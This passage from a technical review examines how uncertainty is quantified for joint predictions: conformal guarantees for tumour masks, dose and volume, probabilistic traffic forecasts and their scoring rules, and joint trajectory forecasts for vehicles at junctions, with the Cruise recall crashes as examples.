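| Every mask misses 10% of the tumour | 10% | 0 |
| Ten masks miss the whole tumour, the others nothing | 10% | 90 |
| Ten masks miss 1% of the tumour, the others nothing | 0.1% | 90 |

Covering the whole tumour in 90% of patients also keeps the average missed share to at most 10%, since no mask can miss more than the whole tumour. Keeping the average missed share to 10% does not ensure full coverage in 90% of patients, as the first row shows. Neither guarantee limits how much of the tumour a mask can miss in any one patient, so the second row is possible under both.

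Davenport prefers coverage of the whole object because a mask that leaves out part of a tumour may lead to inadequate treatment. This argument is strong for radiotherapy, where a tumour can regrow from a few surviving cells. A limit on the average is more useful when software only has to draw a doctor's attention to a polyp, since marking most of it is enough.

Risk control also needs a loss that never rises as the mask grows. The share of tumour missed meets this condition, but the share of marked pixels that are healthy can rise or fall. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the basic procedure can fail by an arbitrary amount for losses of the second kind, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to them. By accounting for the guarantee during training, *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) lowered the false positive rate on polyps by an average of 23–42%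 while keeping the limit on missed tumour.

### Intervals for the dose at every voxel

Once the contours are final, software trained on past treatment plans can predict the dose a new patient's plan should achieve. Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026), in *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, put intervals around such predictions for patients with head and neck cancer. They trained 16 networks on 200 patients and averaged their outputs. The average error within the body was 2.5 Gy, while the prescribed dose to the main target was 70 Gy. They randomly split another 100 patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing, and repeated this 25 times.

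Pooling the errors of all voxels as separate cases would void the guarantee, because patients are exchangeable but individual voxels are not. Each patient therefore has to contribute a single score. Brodeur and colleagues tried two ways of computing it, both with a target of 90%.

The maximum score is the largest error at any voxel in the patient's body. Calibrating on this score gives a single half-width for the intervals around every predicted dose, and these intervals contain the whole true dose map in at least 90% of patients. The quantile score is the error that 90% of the patient's voxels do not exceed. Intervals calibrated on this score contain the true dose at 90% or more of the voxels in at least 90% of patients.

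| Score | Calibration | Median width in organs at risk | Median width in the target | Median width elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Whole body | 56.1 Gy | 45.5 Gy | 43.9 Gy |
| Maximum | Each region separately | 36.5 Gy | 24.8 Gy | 43.9 Gy |
| Quantile | Whole body | 17.9 Gy | 17.9 Gy | 17.7 Gy |
| Quantile | Each region separately | 15.4 Gy | 8.6 Gy | 19.2 Gy |

All four versions came close to their 90% targets. But an interval 56 Gy wide covers most of the allowed range of 0 to 80 Gy, so it gives a doctor almost no information. One badly predicted voxel anywhere in the body is enough to widen the maximum-score interval at all the others.

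The quantile intervals are narrower because their guarantee is weaker. A tenth of the voxels may be wrong by any amount, and those voxels could be concentrated in the spinal cord. Calibrating each region separately reduces this danger, but Brodeur and colleagues put all the organs at risk into one region, so the region could meet the guarantee while a small organ within it did not. They suggest calibrating individual organs. As with separate sets for each boundary segment, however, the guarantee is weaker for all the regions at once. For three regions at 90% each, it is only 70%.

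They also adapted the intervals to each patient by dividing every error by how much the networks' predictions differed at that voxel. With the quantile score and separate regions, this narrowed the intervals outside the target and the organs at risk from 19.2 to 12.6 Gy. With the maximum score and whole-body calibration, it widened the intervals in the organs at risk to the full 80 Gy, because a single voxel where the networks predict nearly the same wrong dose produces an enormous score.

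A deeper problem is that one patient can have several good plans. A doctor may accept a high dose to one parotid gland, which makes saliva, to spare the other. If either gland could be the one spared, the interval for each must run from a low dose to a high one. The combined set then includes a plan with a high dose to both glands, which no doctor would choose. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that future sets should account for how voxels depend on one another and target clinically important properties of the plan.

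### An interval for tumour volume

Doctors who monitor a meningioma, a common and often slow-growing brain tumour, need to know whether a change in its measured volume is growth or measurement error. In *Segmenting with Confidence*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues trained networks on 1,655 scans from 788 patients to give a 95% interval for the volume. The interval is based on the networks' uncertainty and lacks the guarantee that conformal calibration provides.

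Each of five networks outputs a Beta distribution at every voxel, which describes how sure the network is about the probability of tumour there. The program mixes the five distributions and finds a low and a high plausible probability for each voxel. It makes one mask from the low values and another from the high values, and the volumes of these masks are the ends of the interval.

Using the low value for every voxel at once means assuming that all the voxels' errors move together. If some of the errors cancel out, the interval should be too wide, but it was slightly too narrow, so the networks must have been overconfident about some voxels. The support for the 95% figure therefore comes from Guennoun and colleagues' tests on 68 scans from 43 other patients.

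| Method | Share of 95% intervals that contained the true volume |
|---|---|
| Five networks of three different designs | 93% |
| Five networks of the same design | 87% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, two settings | 66% and 72% |

The two groups of five networks differ by only about four scans, which is weak evidence that mixing designs helps. Dropout's shortfall is much larger. This matters because Buchner and colleagues describe a system that uses dropout to draw 95% confidence bands around the target after prostate surgery, meant to show doctors which parts of the contour to review. A band for a contour differs from an interval for a volume, but the meningioma result is a good reason to check such bands against real cases before trusting the 95%.

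### How far the promise holds

Conformal coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over patients. A hospital that calibrates a 90% set on 50 patients has about an 11% chance of getting a true coverage below 85%. With 1,000 patients, the true coverage is usually within 2 percentage points of the target.

The tests on polyps and dose also split their cases at random between calibration and testing. This makes the two groups exchangeable by design, so good coverage confirms that the procedure works when its main assumption is true. It doesn't show whether the procedure would work at a hospital with different scanners, patients or habits. Suppose a hospital adopts a 4 mm margin calibrated elsewhere to contain the target in 90% of patients, but its doctors draw every target 1 mm further out. The margin will then contain the target only in cases where 3 mm would have been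 enough before. If 3 mm was enough for 75% of the original patients, coverage drops to 75%.

The meningioma study tested its networks on 353 patients from a second hospital, at Duke University. *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (2026), the published version, reports a median Dice score of 0.92 for these patients and concludes that the model generalises. The Dice score measures how accurate the mask is, and the preprint gives no coverage for the volume intervals at Duke. The study also used only the five networks of the same design there, and their intervals had done worse at the first hospital.

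A good average can also hide poor results for a subgroup within one hospital. The meningioma networks were less accurate and less consistent on tumours smaller than 1 cubic centimetre. An engineer can calibrate separately for such a group, but each group then needs at least nine patients of its own for 90% coverage, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%, and few hospitals have 99 carefully outlined cases of a rare tumour.

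In the calibration data, the true tumour shape is whatever an expert drew, as it was for the models trained on radiologists' outlines. Even a set with perfect coverage can therefore leave out cancer cells that the expert did not suspect.

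## Traffic speeds across a road network, and how a joint forecast is scored

Road detectors keep recording, so traffic engineers can check a forecast within the hour. Traffic researchers can therefore test a joint distribution far more thoroughly than radiotherapy planners, who may never learn exactly where a tumour ended. In practice, traffic researchers often score each sensor separately or score only the total over all sensors, and both methods can miss errors in the predicted correlations between roads.

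### Sensors, graphs and a one-hour forecast

Most public traffic data come from loop detectors, which are wire coils under the road surface. Two widely used datasets, METR-LA and PEMS-BAY, contain traffic speeds from Los Angeles County and the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the survey *Large Models for Time Series and Spatio-Temporal Data* (2023). *LargeST* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced a far larger dataset of traffic flow, the number of vehicles that pass in each interval. All three datasets have a reading every five minutes.

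The usual task is to predict the next 12 readings at every sensor from the last 12, so each forecast covers one hour.

| Collection | Sensors | Period | Numbers in one forecast | Distinct entries in their covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | 207 | March–June 2012 | 2,484 | 3.1 million |
| PEMS-BAY | 325 | January–June 2017 | 3,900 | 7.6 million |
| LargeST | 8,600 | 2017–2021 | 103,200 | 5.3 billion |

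Most models also take a graph of the road network as input. The connection between two sensors a driving distance d apart has strength exp(−d²/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of all the distances, and is dropped if its strength is below a threshold. A graph neural network repeatedly mixes each sensor's features with those of its neighbours.

Liu and colleagues built their collection because the older ones cover at most six months and a few hundred sensors, while California has nearly 20,000. Many models developed on the small collections did not scale to the large one. Their data also show that the uncertainty changes. In 2019, flow varied more in the morning peak than in the evening peak, and both peaks drifted over the year.

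### A trip over twenty links

Suppose a trip crosses 20 links, or stretches of road, and each takes 60 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. If every pair of links has correlation ρ, the variance of the total time T is

Var(T) = 20 · 10² + 20 · 19 · ρ · 10².

With independent links, the variance is 2,000 and the standard deviation 45 seconds. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 21,000 and the standard deviation 145 seconds. The forecast for each link is the same in both cases. But if the times are Gaussian, the correlation raises the chance of arriving more than two minutes late from 0.4% to 20%. A driver who wants to be on time for 95% of trips has to allow almost 4 extra minutes instead of 1 minute 14 seconds.

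Positive correlation between two quantities makes their sum more uncertain and their difference less uncertain. Suppose one route is a minute faster than another on average, and both have a standard deviation of 145 seconds. The route with the lower average is quicker 61% of the time if the two are independent and 74% of the time if their correlation is 0.8. How a signal controller divides green time between two approaches to a junction also depends on a difference, the one between their queues. An evacuation depends on whether all the ways out fail together. If each of two roads has a 10% chance of being blocked, the chance that both are blocked is 1% if they are independent and 10% if one flood would close both.

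A driver who sets out now reaches the twentieth link about 20 minutes later, so the uncertainty in total travel time also depends on how errors on one road now are correlated with errors on another road later. Moghadas, Rodrigo Bonet and colleagues (2026), in *Teger*, found that forecast errors at neighbouring sensors in Brussels stayed correlated for roughly 40 minutes.

Congestion makes this dependence hard to model. A road is usually either flowing or jammed, so the distribution of its speeds has two peaks with little between them. The queue behind a crash also grows upstream, reaching one detector after another, so a slow reading at one detector helps predict a slow reading a few minutes later, mainly at the next detector upstream.

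### Gaussian errors that last

One approach keeps the Gaussian and gives it a covariance that a network can learn. Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Multivariate Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting with Correlated Errors*, start from a model called GPVar, which writes the errors at time t as

η_t = L_t r_t + ε_t.

Here r_t is a short list of standard normal numbers that all sensors share, L_t holds each sensor's response to them, and ε_t is independent noise. Other researchers used the same low-rank form for tumour masks and lane lines. GPVar draws a new r_t at every time step, so its errors are independent over time. Zheng and Sun change this in three steps.

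1. They let each number in r keep some of its value from one time step to the next. A matrix C_t holds the correlations between the steps. It is a weighted mix of patterns in which correlation fades quickly or slowly, plus one with no correlation at all.
2. The network chooses the weights from recent data, so the correlation can change with the time of day. On one hourly dataset, it was strongest around 17:00.
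3. When forecasting, the program takes the errors it has just made and applies the Gaussian conditioning formula to correct the next forecast. It draws a sample, treats that as the next observation, and repeats the procedure until it reaches the end of the hour.

The shared numbers keep the computation small. With 10 of them and a window of 12 steps, the program has to invert a 120 × 120 matrix, instead of the 2,484 × 2,484 matrix that a full covariance for METR-LA would require.

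Each sensor's marginal distribution for the next step is a bell curve, so when traffic could be either flowing or jammed, the model puts much of its probability on speeds in between. The model also has trouble representing the direction in which congestion spreads. It sets the covariance between errors at time steps i and j to C_ij L_i L_jᵀ. If the sensors' responses L hardly change between the two steps, this matrix is nearly symmetric, so the covariance between an error on road A now and one on road B in five minutes is about the same as that between an error on B now and one on A in five minutes. When a jam travels from A to B, the first covariance should be larger. The neural network that predicts the mean could capture the direction, but GPVar runs it on each sensor's history separately.

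### A copula with separate marginals

Sklar's theorem states that any joint distribution can be split into its marginal distributions and a copula, a joint distribution over ranks that describes how the variables depend on each other. Salinas, Bohlke-Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *High-Dimensional Multivariate Forecasting with Low-Rank Gaussian Copula Processes*, use this split to model the dependence as Gaussian while giving each series its own marginal distribution.

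1. For each sensor, the program takes the last 100 readings and works out what share of them lies at or below any given value. This turns a reading into a rank between 0 and 1.
2. It converts the rank into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A reading at the 30th percentile becomes −0.52.
3. A recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time, predicts the mean and covariance of these normal scores. The covariance again has a low-rank part, of rank 10, plus independent noise.
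4. To make a forecast, the program draws a set of scores from this Gaussian and converts each one back into a reading through the ranks of its own sensor.

This procedure preserves speed distributions with two peaks. Suppose two neighbouring roads were each jammed in 30% of recent readings and the predicted scores are standard normal. Every score below −0.52 then becomes a jammed speed. If the scores have a correlation of 0.8, both roads are jammed in 21% of samples, exactly one in 18% and neither in 61%. If the scores were independent, the figures would be 9%, 42% and 49%.

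But 100 readings at five-minute intervals cover little more than eight hours. If a road has been clear all that time, the model cannot forecast the day's first jam, because it cannot produce a speed below the lowest in its recent record. A Gaussian copula also weakens the link between roads in extreme conditions. With a correlation of 0.5, a road whose neighbour is in the slowest 5% of its range has a 24% chance of being in its own slowest 5%, but for the slowest 0.1% the chance is only 5%. A real snowstorm strengthens the link, because it slows every road at once.

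This model also represents the spread of jams poorly. The recurrent network uses each sensor's own history, and the copula links sensors only within one time step. A slowdown at A therefore does not raise the predicted chance of a later slowdown at B beyond what B's own readings indicate.

### Diffusion over the sensor graph

A diffusion model turns noise into a complete forecast without assuming that the forecast distribution is Gaussian. Diffusion models generate outlines of lung nodules in the same way. *DiffSTG* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) was the first to apply diffusion to a graph of sensors.

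1. The program puts the past hour and the next hour for all sensors into one table. A copy of the table with the future blanked out serves as the condition.
2. The network that removes the noise takes the blanked copy and the road graph as inputs, along with the noisy table. Some of its layers look along the time axis at several scales, such as 15 and 30 minutes, and others mix information between neighbouring sensors.
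3. After the last denoising step, the program keeps the second half of the table as the forecast.

Each sample is one possible hour of traffic across the whole network. No formula restricts its shape, so one sample could contain a jam that moves upstream while another has free-flowing traffic throughout. DiffSTG produces the whole hour at once, which also saves time. It took about 1 second to generate 32 samples for a network of 41 air-quality stations, while TimeGrad, an earlier diffusion model that generates one time step after another, took 672 seconds.

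Another shortcut is to count the nearly finished table from the second-to-last step as an extra sample. That table and the finished one come from the same starting noise and will almost always both show a jam or both show none, so the extra sample adds little information about how often jams happen. The main results use only eight samples per forecast, so a jam with a 10% chance would be missing from all eight 43% of the time.

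### Three scores and a sum

Researchers compare these models with proper scoring rules. The standard one for a single number is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a forecast X and an observed value y it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. Lower is better, and for a forecast of one certain value the score is simply the absolute error. Suppose a road is equally likely to flow at 100 km/h or to crawl at 30. A forecaster who predicts exactly 65 km/h scores 35 every time. One who gives each speed a 50% chance scores 35 − 17.5 = 17.5.

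The energy score extends this to a list of numbers by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two lists:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

It has the same construction as the generalised energy distance for tumour masks, but with one observed outcome in place of several readers.

Scheuerer and Hamill introduced the variogram score in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities* (2015). It compares differences between pairs:

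VS = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ ( |yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p )².

The user can choose the weights w to emphasise some pairs, such as neighbouring roads. The value of p is usually 0.5 or 1. If two roads always have similar speeds, a forecast that treats them as independent will predict differences that are too large.

Salinas and colleagues used a fourth measure, CRPS-Sum, which is the ordinary CRPS calculated after adding up all the series in both the forecast and the observations.

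The four scores respond differently to forecast errors on the 20-link trip. Suppose the true link times are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5. The table gives the percentage by which three kinds of error worsen each expected score, compared with a perfect forecast. The variogram score uses equal weights and p = 0.5.

| Score | Correlation ignored | Every link 10 s too slow | Half the links 10 s too slow, half 10 s too fast |
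|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, averaged over links | 0% | 48% | 48% |
| Energy score | 2% | 40% | 51% |
| CRPS-Sum | 17% | 88% | 0% |
| Variogram score | 20% | 0% | 129% |

The average CRPS uses only the marginals, so it cannot detect a wrong correlation. CRPS-Sum misses errors that cancel out, and the variogram score misses an error that all links share. The energy score is sensitive to all three, but it worsens by only 2% when a forecast makes the spread of the total less than a third of its true size.

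### How noise beat a leading model

Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues (2022), in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods*, showed that the weakness of CRPS-Sum can change how forecasts rank. They compared the copula model with two trivial forecasts on daily exchange rates for eight currencies. The first averaged the latest values of all eight currencies and predicted that number for each, plus a little noise. The second repeated each currency's latest value, also with a little noise.

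| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula model | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same value for every currency | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each currency's latest value | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first trivial forecast is useless for any single currency, and its CRPS is 48 times that of the copula model. It scores better on CRPS-Sum because the average multiplied by eight gives the right total. A traffic model that predicted the city's average speed for every road would have the same advantage. The second trivial forecast scores better than the copula model on all three measures. This suggests that the copula model had learned little about these exchange rates, and it is no evidence against CRPS-Sum.

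Koochali and colleagues also varied the correlation between two artificial series. CRPS-Sum reacted to a wrong correlation when the true one was negative, but hardly at all when it was positive. The score can still detect wrong correlations in traffic, where roads mostly slow down together, because the effect of small positive correlations grows with the number of series. This is why the penalty reaches 17% for 20 links. However, opposite errors can still cancel out, regardless of the number of series.

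### Which scores detect a wrong correlation

The energy score's weakness in detecting wrong correlations has been known for longer. Pinson and Tastu (2013), in *Discrimination ability of the Energy score*, worked out the most extreme Gaussian case, in which all the numbers are perfectly correlated and the forecast treats them as independent. With two numbers, the expected score is only 7.4% worse than for a perfect forecast. The gap grows with the number of dimensions but levels off below 15%. Smaller errors in the correlation have less effect. For two numbers with a true correlation of 0.8, forecasting a correlation of 0.4 makes the expected score less than 2% worse.

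A small penalty is a problem because researchers can only estimate it, using a limited number of test cases and a limited number of samples from each forecast. Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts*, tested what each score can detect under these conditions. They built pairs of distributions, one as the truth and the other as a forecast with a known fault. They then estimated each score's power, the chance that it detects the fault in 30 test cases. The false alarm rate was 5%, so a power of 0.05 is no better than chance.

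To make the faults comparable, they sized each one so that the log-likelihood would detect it 80% of the time. This score, the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the observed outcome, is the most sensitive possible, but many samplers cannot compute it. The study also included the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the forecast's mean and covariance. The table gives the best power over all numbers of samples, averaged over problems of different dimension.

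| Fault in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid–Sebastiani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All means too high | 0.77–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Correlation between all variables missing | 0.08–0.09 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Correlation within separate pairs missing | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One cluster of outcomes missing | 0.09 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The ranges come from two ways of computing the same score. The Dawid–Sebastiani score had an advantage in the middle two rows because the artificial data there were Gaussian.

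In detecting missing positive correlations, the energy score reached a power of 0.5 only with 16 variables and at least 8,192 samples per forecast. It kept a power of 0.2 up to 64 variables with at least 512 samples. The variogram score kept a power of 0.2 up to 128 variables and depended less on the number of samples. By comparison, a one-hour forecast for METR-LA has 2,484 variables. Either score would need hundreds or thousands of test cases to match the log-likelihood.

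The last row of the table matters most for congestion. A forecast is missing a cluster of outcomes if it leaves out the jammed state or one of two places where a jam could form, and none of the four scores reliably detected this fault.

Marcotte and colleagues also ran a more realistic test. They fitted a model to the output of solar power stations, treated it as the truth and then removed all its correlations. With 9,864 variables, 30 test cases and only 100 samples, the energy score, the variogram score and the log-likelihood all detected the change every time, so this fault was easier to find than those in the artificial tests. Removing the correlations cut profit by 2.3% for a simulated operator who had to choose which stations to run and how much electricity to promise. Adding a small constant to every forecast cut profit by 5.1%, but the energy score detected it only 19% of the time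 and the variogram score did no better than chance. CRPS always detected the constant but did no better than chance on the missing correlations. The energy and variogram scores can therefore expose a model that ignores strong dependence between roads, but comparing two models with slightly different correlations needs far more test data than researchers usually have.

### What the traffic results support

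These tests weaken several published comparisons on traffic data. Salinas and colleagues tested their copula on the hourly occupancy of 963 San Francisco car lanes. Its CRPS-Sum was 0.078, compared with 0.079 for a similar Gaussian model that only rescaled each series. On taxi traffic at 1,214 places in New York, the rescaled Gaussian had the lower average CRPS-Sum, but both models' results varied enormously between training runs. Separate marginals therefore did not clearly help on either dataset, although they helped greatly on Wikipedia page visits, where the counts differ far more from one series to another. The San Francisco test also used only seven forecast periods.

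In Zheng and Sun's results, the gain depended on which network supplied the forecast. The table gives CRPS-Sum without and with errors that persist over time.

| Data | GPVar | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Lane occupancy, San Francisco | 0.110 → 0.065 | 0.072 → 0.098 |
| California highways (PEMS03) | 0.050 → 0.049 | 0.049 → 0.039 |
| Hourly Uber trips | 0.034 → 0.022 | 0.063 → 0.051 |

Five of the six results improved, but the Transformer became 37% worse on lane occupancy. Zheng and Sun note that their method helps less when a series has a strong daily pattern, because the network can use data from the same hour on earlier days.

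The results for the diffusion model, DiffSTG, provide the least evidence about joint forecasts. DiffSTG had a CRPS of 0.06 on traffic flow at 170 California sensors, compared with 0.07 for the best earlier methods. Because these scores are rounded, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a quarter. CRPS also ignores dependence between sensors, so the test could not show whether the sampled jams moved realistically. Wen and colleagues cite similar forecast distributions at nearby air-quality stations as evidence that the model had learned spatial relations, but two stations can have identical marginal distributions and still be independent. DiffSTG's single best guesses were less accurate than those of the leading models that give no uncertainty.

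### Covariances that follow the traffic

Teger, which Moghadas and colleagues tested in Brussels and on three California datasets, directly extends the Gaussian approach. It still models errors that persist over time, but it also uses the road graph to assign low probability to error patterns in which connected sensors err in opposite directions. This makes errors on neighbouring roads correlated without the model having to learn every pair from data. Teger also keeps a running average of each sensor's recent squared errors, which it uses to widen the forecast when speeds on a road become erratic and narrow it when they settle, without retraining.

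The researchers combined Teger with four forecasting networks and compared it with a model that treats errors as persisting over time but does not relate them through the road graph. Over four datasets and three forecast lengths, Teger had the better CRPS-Sum in 46 of 48 comparisons, by 11% on average. At 60 minutes, the gain was about 7% for the three networks that do not use a graph and 1.4% for the one that does. A network that already uses the graph leaves less error for the covariance to explain. In separate tests on two of the networks at 60 minutes, removing the graph worsened the score by 4% to 13%, and removing the correction based on recent errors worsened it by 5% to 9%.

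Moghadas and colleagues acknowledge that their Gaussian cannot represent heavy tails or several modes, so it cannot describe a road where traffic is either flowing or jammed. Their graph is also undirected, and the covariance between time steps has the same near-symmetry as Zheng and Sun's.

They also attached Teger to Chronos and Chronos 2. These foundation models are large networks trained on many kinds of time series, and users can apply them to new data without further training. The original Chronos forecasts one series at a time, so its output doesn't show how sensors vary together. Chronos 2 can take related series as input together, but it still outputs only marginals, as separate quantiles for each series. For forecasts an hour ahead on the Brussels data, Teger lowered the CRPS-Sum from 0.180 to 0.174 for Chronos and from 0.168 to 0.165 for Chronos 2.

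Correlation may not be the main reason for these gains, because Teger also uses recent errors to correct the forecast for each sensor. For Chronos 2, average CRPS, which ignores correlation, improved by 3.7%, twice as much as CRPS-Sum.

### Testing the dependence directly

A cleaner experiment changes only the correlations. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) does this for forecasts at measuring stations. It keeps each variable's mean and variance, replaces the predicted correlations with zeros or with fixed averages from the training data, and scores the forecasts again. It also swaps the predicted correlations between forecasts for different stations and dates. If the scores stay the same after a swap, the model has learned only a general pattern. The paper uses the log-likelihood, the energy score and the variogram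 score together, which reduces the risk that a weakness in one score determines the result.

Two other papers from autumn 2026 also use scores that assess more than the marginals. *When to Trust Memory* (2026), which forecasts changing conditions across a network, reports the energy score as well as CRPS. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) deals with the gap between one car and the next. Errors in speed add up over time, so errors in the gap are strongly correlated. The paper fits the model once with the energy score and once with the variogram score. If the two fits disagree, the model's correlations are probably wrong.

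For routing, an engineer can also score forecasts of travel time, which is what drivers care about. The program draws samples of the whole network, converts the speeds on a few hundred real routes into travel times, and computes the CRPS of each route's total time. Errors can still cancel within one route, but they are less likely to cancel on all the routes that share some of its roads. Speeds have to be converted within each sample because travel time is not proportional to speed. On a kilometre of road with an average speed of 60 km/h, a drop to 30 adds 60 seconds, while a rise to 90 saves only 20.

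None of the traffic forecasters described here has passed a test of that kind on a working road system. Their developers scored them on recorded data, without connecting them to traffic signals, a routing service or an evacuation plan, so an 11% better CRPS-Sum is not yet evidence of shorter queues or more punctual arrivals.

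## Two vehicles at a junction: from separate paths to joint futures

Automated vehicles on public streets already use forecasts of how other road users will move, and a wrong forecast can contribute to a crash within seconds. Two crashes in San Francisco led Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to recall its driving software.

On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was making an unprotected left turn, across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming vehicle was travelling at about 40 mph, above the 25 mph limit, in a lane for buses and right turns. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software predicted that this vehicle would turn right into the Cruise car's path, so the car braked hard. The vehicle instead went straight and hit the rear right side of the Cruise car.

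The recall covered 80 units. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless turns of this kind and cited a police finding that the speeding vehicle was most at fault. It said the software had to choose between two risks and picked the one that looked less serious at the time.

The second crash, on 23 March 2023, involved an articulated bus. The Cruise car first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one as the bus pulled out of a stop. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow it. The bus was slowing down, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. This recall covered 300 units. The regulator, NHTSA (2023), said the fault could arise with articulated vehicles in general, including tractor trailers.

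In the first crash, the software predicted the wrong one of two manoeuvres. In the second, it correctly assumed that the two sections would move together but mispredicted the motion of the section it could not see. Cruise did not explain in either filing how the software represented uncertainty, so we cannot tell from them whether a better joint forecast would have prevented the crashes.

### Who goes first

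Suppose two cars reach a narrow crossing at the same moment, and each goes first with probability 1/2. A few seconds later, the car that went is 20 metres past its stop line and the other is still waiting at its own. Each position has a standard deviation of 1 metre.

A separate forecast for each car correctly gives it a 50% chance of having gone. But multiplying the two forecasts gives a 25% chance that both cars went and a 25% chance that both waited, though neither ever happens. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that basing each forecast on every car's past movement does not solve this. Both forecasts then reflect the same situation, but they still don't specify that one driver yields when the other goes.

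A single Gaussian can include the dependence between the cars and still predict the wrong outcome. With the correct values, each car's position has a mean of 10 metres and a variance of 101, and the correlation between the two positions is −0.99. But the Gaussian peaks between the real outcomes, as it did for the car at the fork, with both cars halfway into the crossing.

| Forecast | One car through, one waiting | Both through | Both waiting | Both 5–15 m past their lines |
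|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Separate forecasts, multiplied | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Gaussian with the right mean and covariance | 58% | 0% | 0% | 34% |

In the remaining 8% of the Gaussian's cases, only one car is halfway in. The zeros in the table are chances below one in a million. The negative correlation removes the two impossible outcomes of the separate forecasts but adds a new one that looks like a collision.

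### A covariance between road users

Tang, Zhong and colleagues developed this Gaussian approach for neural networks in *Collaborative Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting* (2021). For m road users, their network outputs an m × m covariance matrix for each coordinate at each future moment. Like the structured models for images, the network predicts a factor of the inverse matrix, which avoids an unstable inversion during training.

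They also derived a version from the multivariate Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. A Laplace variable behaves like a Gaussian one whose covariance Σ is multiplied by a random number z. Instead of averaging over z, their network outputs a single value for it, and training minimises

½ [q/z + m log z + log |Σ|],

where q is the squared Mahalanobis distance. This is the ordinary Gaussian loss for a covariance of zΣ, so the forecast for any one scene still has a Gaussian's thin tails.

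On artificial paths of three road users with a known Gaussian distribution, modelling the full covariance matrix reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions from 6.68 to 0.40. On real drives, Tang and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the single predicted path. The largest gain was on nuScenes, where the average error after 6 seconds fell from 9.79 to 9.22 metres. In the other 15 comparisons, the final error fell by 0 to 29 centimetres. Modelling the covariance therefore helped the networks predict the average path more accurately, but these tests do not show whether the predicted covariances were right.

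The method also relates road users only within the same moment, so it cannot express that a car braking now will let another through three seconds later. Like any single Gaussian, it cannot represent the crossing.

### A few futures for the whole scene

The crossing can be described by a short list of two outcomes, car A going first or car B going first, each with probability 1/2. *Scene Transformer* (Ngiam, Caine and colleagues, 2021), from Google Research and Waymo, presents a network that produces such lists. Each entry gives a path for every road user and one probability for the whole scene.

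During training, the program adds up the errors of all road users in each predicted future and improves only the future closest to what happened. The same method produces separate forecasts if the program instead picks the closest path for each road user independently. Ngiam and colleagues could therefore compare joint and separate forecasts from the same network.

They used the interactive part of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, where a model receives one second of movement and predicts the paths of two interacting road users over the next eight seconds. To turn separate forecasts into joint ones, they formed all 36 pairs from the six paths predicted for each road user and kept the six pairs with the highest product of probabilities. The table gives the error at 8 seconds, averaged over the two road users, for the best of six futures.

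| Type of pair | Separate forecasts, paired afterwards | Trained on joint futures |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 5.04 m | 4.08 m |
| With a pedestrian | 3.87 m | 3.19 m |
| With a cyclist | 5.41 m | 4.65 m |

Joint training reduced the error by 14–19%, although the network still predicted all road users and not only the two that counted.

The network also handles interactions efficiently. Its attention layers, which let each element of the scene draw on information from others, alternate between comparing the moments in one road user's path and comparing the road users present at one moment. For 30 road users and 90 time steps, this takes about 320,000 comparisons, whereas comparing every element with every other would take 7.3 million. The alternating design was also slightly more accurate on another dataset.

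A short list of futures works for one junction but not for many. Three independent junctions with two outcomes each have eight combinations, too many for a list of six. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) discuss another drawback of improving only the closest future. The other futures receive little training, so several may end up nearly identical, which makes it hard for the network to rank them by confidence.

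### Reactions and compatibility

Another way to get a joint distribution is to predict one road user first and the other in response:

P(A, B) = P(A) · P(B | A).

This can describe any dependence between two road users. In the crossing, A goes or waits with equal probability, and B then does the opposite. M2I, a 2022 model, works this way. *Chatting about Conditional Trajectory Prediction* (2026) describes it as labelling one road user the influencer and the other the reactor. M2I forecasts the influencer alone, then predicts a path for the reactor that is consistent with that forecast.

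The difficulty is assigning the roles. *SSL-Interactions* (2024) notes that M2I needs an additional network to predict them, which can introduce errors and may not work well with many road users. According to *JAM* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025), the influencer is by definition whichever road user reaches the point of conflict first. At the crossing, nobody knows which vehicle that will be, so a program that commits to one influencer may lose half of the possible futures.

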